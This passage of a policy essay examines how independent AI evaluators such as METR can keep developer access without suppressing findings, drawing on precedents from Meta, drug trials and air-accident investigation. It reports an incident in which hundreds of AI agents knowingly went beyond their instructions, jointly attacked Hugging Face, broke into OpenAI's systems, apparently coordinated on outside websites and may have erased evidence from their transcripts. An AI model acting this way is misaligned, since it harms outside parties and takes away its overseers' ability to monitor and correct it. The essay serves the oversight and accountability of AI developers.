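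- "To our conclusions" makes METR the judge of importance, and only for its answers to the seven questions. A fact about the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems could be alarming and still have no bearing on any of them.

Readers can therefore be fairly confident that OpenAI didn't secretly remove something that would have changed METR's answers. METR and Redwood could not independently give readers that much assurance about redactions in their overlapping review of OpenAI's monitoring, as Reuters reported. But readers would be badly mistaken to take the sentence to mean that OpenAI hid nothing important about the incident.

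### The admission about future access

METR admitted in a footnote near the front of the report that worries about deterring developers had affected judgement calls in drafting it. It added in the same footnote that the investigators stood by their "substantive claims and conclusions" on the questions in scope.

Both statements can be true. An investigator can believe every sentence in a report and still have chosen a gentler word, moved an embarrassing fact to a footnote or decided not to fight over a redaction. The investigators stood by their claims, but they didn't say that they would have written the same report if they had never needed OpenAI again.

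The investigators sent OpenAI six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI returned comments or redactions four times. METR said that in response, besides making redactions, it had made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes surely improved the report, since OpenAI's staff knew how the systems worked and a draft that three tired people had written in a few days probably needed clearer structure. But a change of emphasis can matter as much as a correction, and readers don't know which passages changed.

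METR doesn't seem to have softened its findings about the agents. It reported that hundreds of them knew the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway, which is about as bad as a finding of this kind could be. It is more likely to have softened what it said about OpenAI. METR called the company "very forthcoming" and the exercise an "excellent precedent". It may well have meant both, but an evaluator would also write this to protect its relationship with the company.

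In the report's section on scope, METR listed the later break-in to OpenAI's systems as excluded but didn't say how much this mattered. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood, was blunter. He told reporters that the investigation had covered "a small part" of what went on and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to The Indian Express. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Shlegeris wasn't one of the three investigators, and they may have disagreed with him, but the report would have been better if METR had explained to readers how much the exclusion mattered.

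METR could have made its admission more useful by giving examples. A sentence such as "OpenAI asked us to move this finding out of the summary, and we agreed" would let readers correct for the change. Without examples, readers know that something in the report may be slightly off, but not where. The admission is still far better than silence, which would have left outsiders to guess at the pressure, with no evidence that METR was aware of it.

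### The critics and the replies

Most critics objected to OpenAI's terms more than to the investigators' work. The Indian Express article, first published in The New York Times, objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the investigation to one week. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, said trade secrets don't excuse limiting access, since people can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

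Some readers online went further and said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite METR next time. Others thought three people were far too few, or objected to using a model that had taken part in the incident. One argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they realised the events leading up to the attack fell partly outside the period they were investigating.

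Politicians and policy experts wanted to take the decision away from OpenAI. Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body that could compel companies to testify and hand over documents, and could work with groups like METR. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when the company's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in overseeing the work with outside auditors. The office also asked when OpenAI had realised its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this. The investigators couldn't have answered these questions, because the agreement didn't let them examine OpenAI's conduct.

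OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. It said the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry" and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. OpenAI did expand the data available to the investigators twice, first during the opening visit and again in mid-August, and they had ten times as much computing capacity at the end as at the beginning. It also published its own account of the full two months, though in less depth. But METR hadn't seen that account beforehand and had no mandate to check it, so the public still had to rely on OpenAI alone for everything outside METR's dates.

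METR's best argument is that the investigators arrived early, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. They could question the people who were collecting the data and ask for more data while it was easy to find. An official inquiry with stronger powers might have taken months to begin. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, so the early start may have improved the company's report too.

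Only some of the criticisms give readers a reason to doubt the findings. One is that the investigators relied on Sol, particularly for the searches that found little or nothing and for the ranking of motives. Another is that they could not run the main model. METR also acknowledged that the small team and short visits left errors uncaught. These limitations do not cast serious doubt on the central finding that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on another company, which the investigators could support with tens of thousands of messages and a nearly complete set of transcripts.

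The objections about dates and excluded questions mainly concern what nobody outside OpenAI has been allowed to investigate. They are strong, but they don't make METR's answers to the seven questions wrong. The two kinds of criticism overlap on one important finding. METR found no case before 13 July in which an agent retroactively erased evidence from its transcript, but the agents broke further into OpenAI's systems over the following six days, and METR could not rule out that they erased such evidence then. Repeating the finding without its end date therefore overstates what METR found.

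The three investigators reached their own conclusions, and nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI changed any of them. But OpenAI chose the dates, could refuse to supply evidence and decided which non-public facts readers would see. OpenAI and METR both called the whole exercise independent, a description that fits the conclusions better than the exercise. Withdrawing in protest would have been a mistake, because it would have left the public with only OpenAI's report. It would be better for someone else to investigate what these three could not, starting with the break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

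## Keeping access without suppressing findings

Evaluators who say they must protect their access may mean that they have to keep a developer's legitimate secrets, a duty they accepted in exchange for seeing the evidence. Or they may mean that they have to avoid findings that might end the relationship. Avoiding such findings is at most a tactic, and METR admitted that this kind of worry had shaped its Hugging Face report.

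Evaluators may withhold information because they promised to keep it confidential or because they want to keep their access. People easily confuse these reasons because "we can't discuss that" covers both. An evaluator can usually tell which applies by imagining that the developer has already ended the relationship for good. It would still have to keep a promise not to reveal a training method, but it would have no reason to leave out an embarrassing failure rate. If it is leaving out that rate now, it is protecting the relationship.

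### How METR keeps developers' secrets

METR has described its confidentiality practice as of February 2026. It sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and labels documents and Slack channels with the level so that staff don't have to remember it. The strictest rules cover unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR is testing them and who made them. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and to its developer as "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows the real names. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

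METR also warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something. If they truthfully denied testing four developers' models and declined to comment on a fifth, anyone could guess that they had tested the fifth, so they need to decline to comment on all five. METR lists forecasting on public prediction markets as another easy mistake, because a forecast can reveal what the forecaster knows.

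When METR staff comment on developers, they must rely only on public information and say so. They can point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But METR asks them not to make sweeping claims outside official statements, for example that no developer's AI is anywhere near being able to do a particular task.

Developers probably wouldn't let METR in without rules like these, but the rules also harm public debate. Suppose a senator says that no AI can yet break into a bank's network by itself, and a METR researcher watched an unreleased model do it last week. She can't correct him. She couldn't confirm his claim if it were true either, because people could then infer from her silence about other claims that those were false. If she commented on the public evidence alone, she would be defending a view she knew to be out of date, and the words "based on public information"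 wouldn't warn anybody of that. Saying nothing would be more honest, but it would leave the debate without one of the few people who knew the answer.

Official reports can make up for some of this. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR drew on four companies' internal models and published conclusions about them as a group, so readers learned what such agents could plausibly do without learning which company each belonged to. If evaluators published such combined findings every few months, their silence between reports would matter less.

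Developers have good reason to worry about leaks to rivals, since a researcher could give away a method just by recommending an experiment she has seen work elsewhere. According to CNA, the METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026 had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The proposed bar on working inside two developers at once is reasonable for an individual researcher, but applying it to whole organisations would make each evaluator depend on a single developer, which the evaluator would then find much harder to criticise.

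Evaluators also have secrets to protect, mainly their tests. An embedded evaluator may run them on the developer's own computers, and if the developer reuses its logs, it could accidentally train a model on the questions. The evaluator can ask for a written promise to keep the tests out of the training data, and can check whether the developer kept it by holding back some of the tasks until after the model's release.

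### The argument for restraint

There is a serious argument for sometimes going easy on a developer:

1. Inside access gives the public knowledge that it can't get in any other way.
2. If an evaluator publishes something harsh, the developer may end that access.
3. The public would then lose more knowledge than it gained from the harsh finding.
4. So an evaluator should sometimes withhold or soften a finding to let the public learn more in the long run.

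The claim about inside access is true, because nobody could have used public information alone to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in nearly as much detail as METR and Redwood did.

It is harder to say how often evaluators lose access after publishing harsh findings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies without uniform rules. Yet OpenAI announced a new assessment by METR less than three months after the Hugging Face report, and Anthropic gave METR its strongest terms after METR had publicly criticised the company's risk reports. These cases are encouraging, but METR is the best-known evaluator and dropping it would have made news, so a small firm might be treated quite differently. METR had also softened the Hugging Face report to an unknown degree, so OpenAI's response doesn't show how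 it would have reacted to a blunter one.

A developer can also reduce access without ending it. Balesni and Korbak, two of the three researchers OpenAI fired, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators could learn less even if their contractual rights stay the same.

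The claim that the public would lose more than it gained depends on how much future access is worth. Some invented numbers help to show where the argument goes wrong. Suppose a finding is worth 10 units of public knowledge, publishing it carries a 30% risk of losing future access, and that access is worth 50. The evaluator should publish if

value of the finding > risk of losing access × value of future access.

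The expected loss is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than 10, so the evaluator should hold back.

Suppose the 50 comes from five more assessments worth 10 each, five being the average number the evaluator can expect before the arrangement ends for some unrelated reason. Routine results account for 4 of each 10, and a serious finding for the other 6. At the next assessment, the expected loss from publishing will again be 15 and the serious finding will be worth only 6, so the evaluator will hold back again. If it does this every time, the public will get only the routine results, so future access is really worth 5 × 4 = 20. The expected loss from publishing today is then 0.3 × 20 = 6, which makes publishing the better choice.

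If the evaluator holds back just this once and plans to publish everything later, each later publication would carry the same 30% risk. It can then expect two more assessments on average instead of five, and future access is again worth 20.

| What the evaluator will do with later serious findings | Value of future access | Expected loss from publishing now | Better choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
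| Publish them all, at no risk | 50 | 15 | Hold back |
| Withhold them all | 20 | 6 | Publish |
| Publish them all, at a 30% risk each time | 20 | 6 | Publish |

With these numbers, holding back makes sense only if the evaluator will somehow be able to publish freely later what it can't publish freely now. If today's finding were worth 5, holding back would be the better choice in every row, and few people would blame an evaluator for leaving out something minor to avoid conflict with the developer. But whatever the numbers, an evaluator should value future access only for what it will be able to tell the public.

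The model leaves out several factors, some of which favour restraint. A harsh report on one company could lead other developers to deny the evaluator access. The developer may also fix the problem after reading the private report, which would give the public part of the benefit without publication.

Other factors the model omits favour publishing. The model treats the 30% as fixed, but a developer that knows its evaluator will back down has a reason to seem easily offended. Readers who learn that an evaluator withholds serious findings will also stop trusting its favourable ones, so even its routine results will lose value. The model also counts only knowledge and leaves out immediate harm, such as customers losing their passwords now, which better research next year won't prevent.

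### "Independence by permission" at Meta

Social media researchers have already tried working inside a company on generous terms. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, let a group of academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Facebook (2020) said it and the researchers would record their plans and hypotheses in advance, publish in open-access journals, and provide data without users' identities so others could check the results. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment publicly.

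Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings. When the first four papers came out in July 2023, he judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the collaboration "independence by permission" and said it wasn't a model for future ones.

The academics controlled the studies' design and interpretation and the papers' framing. In Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), Wagner explained how Meta still influenced what the public learned. It could refuse a study on privacy or legal grounds, and it didn't let the academics invent new features to test. They never had the raw data on individual users. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. One team asked for network data, which shows who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the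 team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had been evasive or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

Meta also influenced the order of publication. It recommended finishing the experiments on its platforms first, and its researchers expected these to show the smallest effects. This may have been innocent, since the experiments were also the quickest to analyse. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook hadn't done much harm to politics, even though at least 13 papers were still to come.

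The academics changed Meta's behaviour once. The company wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, one of its senior executives, before the papers appeared, but it waited after the two lead academics objected strongly. Wagner thought the eventual statement went beyond the evidence. Their objection probably worked because Meta needed credible outsiders and these two took none of its money. But they couldn't make Meta hand over data. In a written assessment quoted in Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Wagner concluded that the company had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

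AI evaluators have used much of their bargaining power to seek editorial control. The Meta studies suggest that a company can give up that control entirely and still shape the results, by choosing which questions researchers can study and by sharing relevant information only when they ask exactly the right question.

### What drug companies could suppress

Medicine has a longer and harsher record of conflicts between keeping access and reporting findings. In the 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, tested the drug deferiprone in patients whose treatment left too much iron in their bodies. The manufacturer, Apotex, sponsored the two trials. In early 1996 she found that the drug might lose its effect over time, which Apotex disputed. The chair of the hospital's research ethics board directed her to inform patients. When she moved to do so, the company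 ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else. In February 1997 she identified a second possible risk, that the drug could worsen liver scarring, and she told patients and regulators despite further threats.

The claim in some accounts that Olivieri broke a confidentiality agreement is too simple, according to a 2001 inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers. The inquiry found that the contract for the trial that had revealed the first risk contained no confidentiality clause, though another trial's contract let Apotex control the data for a year after that trial ended.

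A favourable contract didn't stop Apotex from threatening Olivieri. She needed lawyers, and a doctors' mutual defence organisation provided them for the first two years. Her university was discussing a multimillion-dollar donation with Apotex and did little to help until early 1999. The hospital removed her as director of her programme that January, then agreed within weeks to restore her authority and support her financially if Apotex sued. CAUT represents academics, so it was not neutral about academic freedom, and an earlier review set up by the hospital had found fault with Olivieri. But CAUT's inquiry had documents that the earlier review lacked, and it concluded that the review had relied on incorrect testimony.

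An AI evaluator should expect to need similar backing. A small nonprofit can't count on a university to defend it, even late, so it should arrange legal help before it finds evidence of harm.

In 2001 the University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals announced that they would no longer allow confidentiality clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks. The inquiry wanted research funders to impose the same rule everywhere. Otherwise companies could take their trials to more lenient institutions, in what it called a "race to the bottom".

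Medical journals tried to stop this race by acting together. In *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2007), first published in 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) observed that researchers accepted bad terms because they knew "the sponsor will find someone else who will". Its members said they would not publish studies whose sponsors had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They still allowed sponsors to review a paper for a limited time, such as 30 to 60 days, so the sponsors could apply for patents.

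The editors' next rule required researchers to enter trials in a public register, so that a company couldn't hide a trial whose result it disliked. Drug companies had feared that registration would stifle competition, according to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008), but they wanted to publish in the editors' journals. Around the deadline of September 2005, the number of trials on the main US register rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, according to *The ICMJE and URM* (Van der Weyden, 2007). Two large drug companies gave meaningless descriptions of the treatment in 11% to 22% of their entries, though reporting later improved. In 2007 the United States made registration a legal requirement for many trials.

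Researchers still don't always comply with the rule to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites studies in which they had done so for only 58.6% of rheumatology trials and 69% of Swiss trials.

Reporting of bad results has also improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's own reviews, which cover every relevant trial because companies must report them all to get a drug approved. Journals had accurately reported only 11% of the negative trials of antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002, but 47% (seven of 15) of those for drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. They accurately reported all 15 positive trials of the newer drugs. The numbers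 are small, and Turner and colleagues didn't test what caused the improvement, but it came after the new rules on registration and reporting.

Contracts seem to have changed much less. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. Of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, 29 restricted the researchers' right to publish. In an earlier Danish sample, from 2004, the figure was 41 of 44. Some of the restrictions were mild, such as the right to review a draft, which the journals themselves accept. But in 13 of the 42 trials, researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments. (To see the documents, Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements themselves,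 so they couldn't share their detailed data.)

Registration probably worked better than the rule on contracts because anyone can check a public register, while an editor rarely sees a contract. AI evaluators could copy this by registering every assessment when it begins, with the developer's name, the main questions and an expected publication date. If no report appeared, outsiders would know to ask why. But an entry might reveal an unreleased model, so the register would have to leave out the model's name and perhaps the exact date.

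### Paying for evaluations

METR takes no payment from developers, so none of them can punish it by cutting off its funding. It also can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Besides donations, METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

But refusing payment has drawbacks. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies to hire the people it needs. Researchers who work with social media companies often get the raw data by becoming temporary employees, but the academics in the Meta project gave up that access by refusing Meta's money. Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other countries couldn't have afforded to work unpaid.

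METR accepts free tokens from developers and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew its tokens could disrupt work unrelated to that developer. An evaluator could reduce this risk by disclosing the tokens' value each year and keeping enough money in reserve to buy its own for a few months. Free tokens for a single assessment seem less of a problem, as long as the developer commits to the full amount before the work starts.

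Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view of payment, arguing that evaluators should be "fairly compensated", as in larger and better-established industries. Apollo has a point, since donors may lose interest and a field that depends on them may stay small. But auditing in those industries has had its own failures. Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud while auditing Enron, which was also paying it millions in consulting fees.

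Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a similar worry. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group when Anthropic chose Accenture to carry out embedded evaluations. If Accenture's evaluators published something damaging, Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee. In their open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. That rule seems more important than a ban on fees.

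Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a large developer. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

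This would stop a developer from cutting off a critic's income, but the developer could still refuse to let the critic in. The companies would therefore also have to agree to accept whomever the fund sent. They might also jointly press the fund not to appoint people they would find awkward. Koivula and Tlaie would make evaluators change companies after a set period so that they don't become too dependent on one. But newcomers take time to learn how a developer works, and the Hugging Face investigators were still correcting basic misunderstandings on their third visit. Replacing half the team at a time would help.

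### More evaluators and longer agreements

A developer can more easily drop its only critic than one of several. If three evaluators examine the same question and one publishes a harsh answer, the other two can confirm or dispute it, and they can keep examining the question if the developer ends the critic's access. OpenAI's four pilots don't give this protection, because each assessor has a different task. If OpenAI ended Apollo's work, nobody else would be testing Apollo's four claims.

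With more evaluators, more people also know the developer's secrets and more staff have to spend time answering questions. Developers could reasonably limit duplicate work to the few claims that matter most, such as whether agents have tampered with their monitors. A developer with several evaluators may also give the next contract to the gentlest, much as drug companies could play research institutions off against each other. Evaluators can resist by agreeing on minimum terms and refusing any contract that doesn't meet them, though a new firm with no reputation may be tempted to accept worse terms.

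A standing agreement addresses the fear of losing access more directly. A developer could commit to two years of access and keep the right to end it early only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality. In the invented example, this might cut the risk of losing access from 30% to 5%. Even if future access were worth the full 50, the expected loss would be only 2.5, so a finding worth 10 would easily justify publishing.

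The agreement could also specify which incidents automatically require an investigation by the outside evaluators, such as agents breaking into another company's systems. The evaluators' access would then depend less on how the developer felt about the last report.

Developers would risk being stuck with a careless evaluator for two years. An outside arbitrator could decide whether the evaluator had broken the rules. The evaluator would again face pressure to suppress findings as the renewal date approached. The two sides could avoid some of that pressure by deciding on renewal before the evaluator delivered its last major report.

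### Access required by law

Air accident investigators don't lose access when a company dislikes their findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony from airlines and aircraft makers. The makers still take part in investigations, because nobody else knows their aircraft as well. They can help establish the facts and submit proposed conclusions, but the board writes the official ones.

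The system also protects some secrets. The board publishes transcripts of relevant cockpit conversations but keeps the audio private. It can disclose a trade secret to the public when necessary to protect health and safety, normally after giving the owner a chance to comment. Courts can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute the wording of its reports.

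A similar body for AI could have chosen its own dates for the Hugging Face investigation and followed the agents into OpenAI's systems. Evaluators such as METR could work for it under contract. They would lose their best excuse for holding back findings, because a developer that took offence couldn't end their access.

The comparison with aviation has limits. An air crash is hard to hide, but an AI agent's misconduct may be visible only in the developer's logs, so the law would also have to require developers to keep those logs and report incidents. Accident investigators usually start work after an accident, while AI evaluators also want to study models that haven't harmed anyone yet. They would need the right to inspect developers routinely, which is closer to how governments supervise banks.

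Compulsion also has drawbacks. Staff who must answer an investigator may answer only what she asks, as Meta's researchers apparently did with the academics. A government that can inspect the most powerful models may want to use what it learns for other purposes, and a database of several developers' secrets would be an obvious target for spies. A public body might also struggle to match the salaries that Barnes says METR has to compete with. These are reasons to limit who can see the material and what they can do with it, but they don't justify letting a company choose who investigates it.

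The European Union has moved in this direction for social media. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, which addresses one of Wagner's main complaints about the Meta project. In the United States, NPR reported that the White House accord of September 2026 signalled that the government would not regulate AI for now. Until that changes, developers could put several of the aviation rules into their contracts with evaluators. They could let someone else choose the investigator after a serious incident, help to establish the facts without editing the conclusions, and allow the release of a trade secret when people need the information to stay safe.
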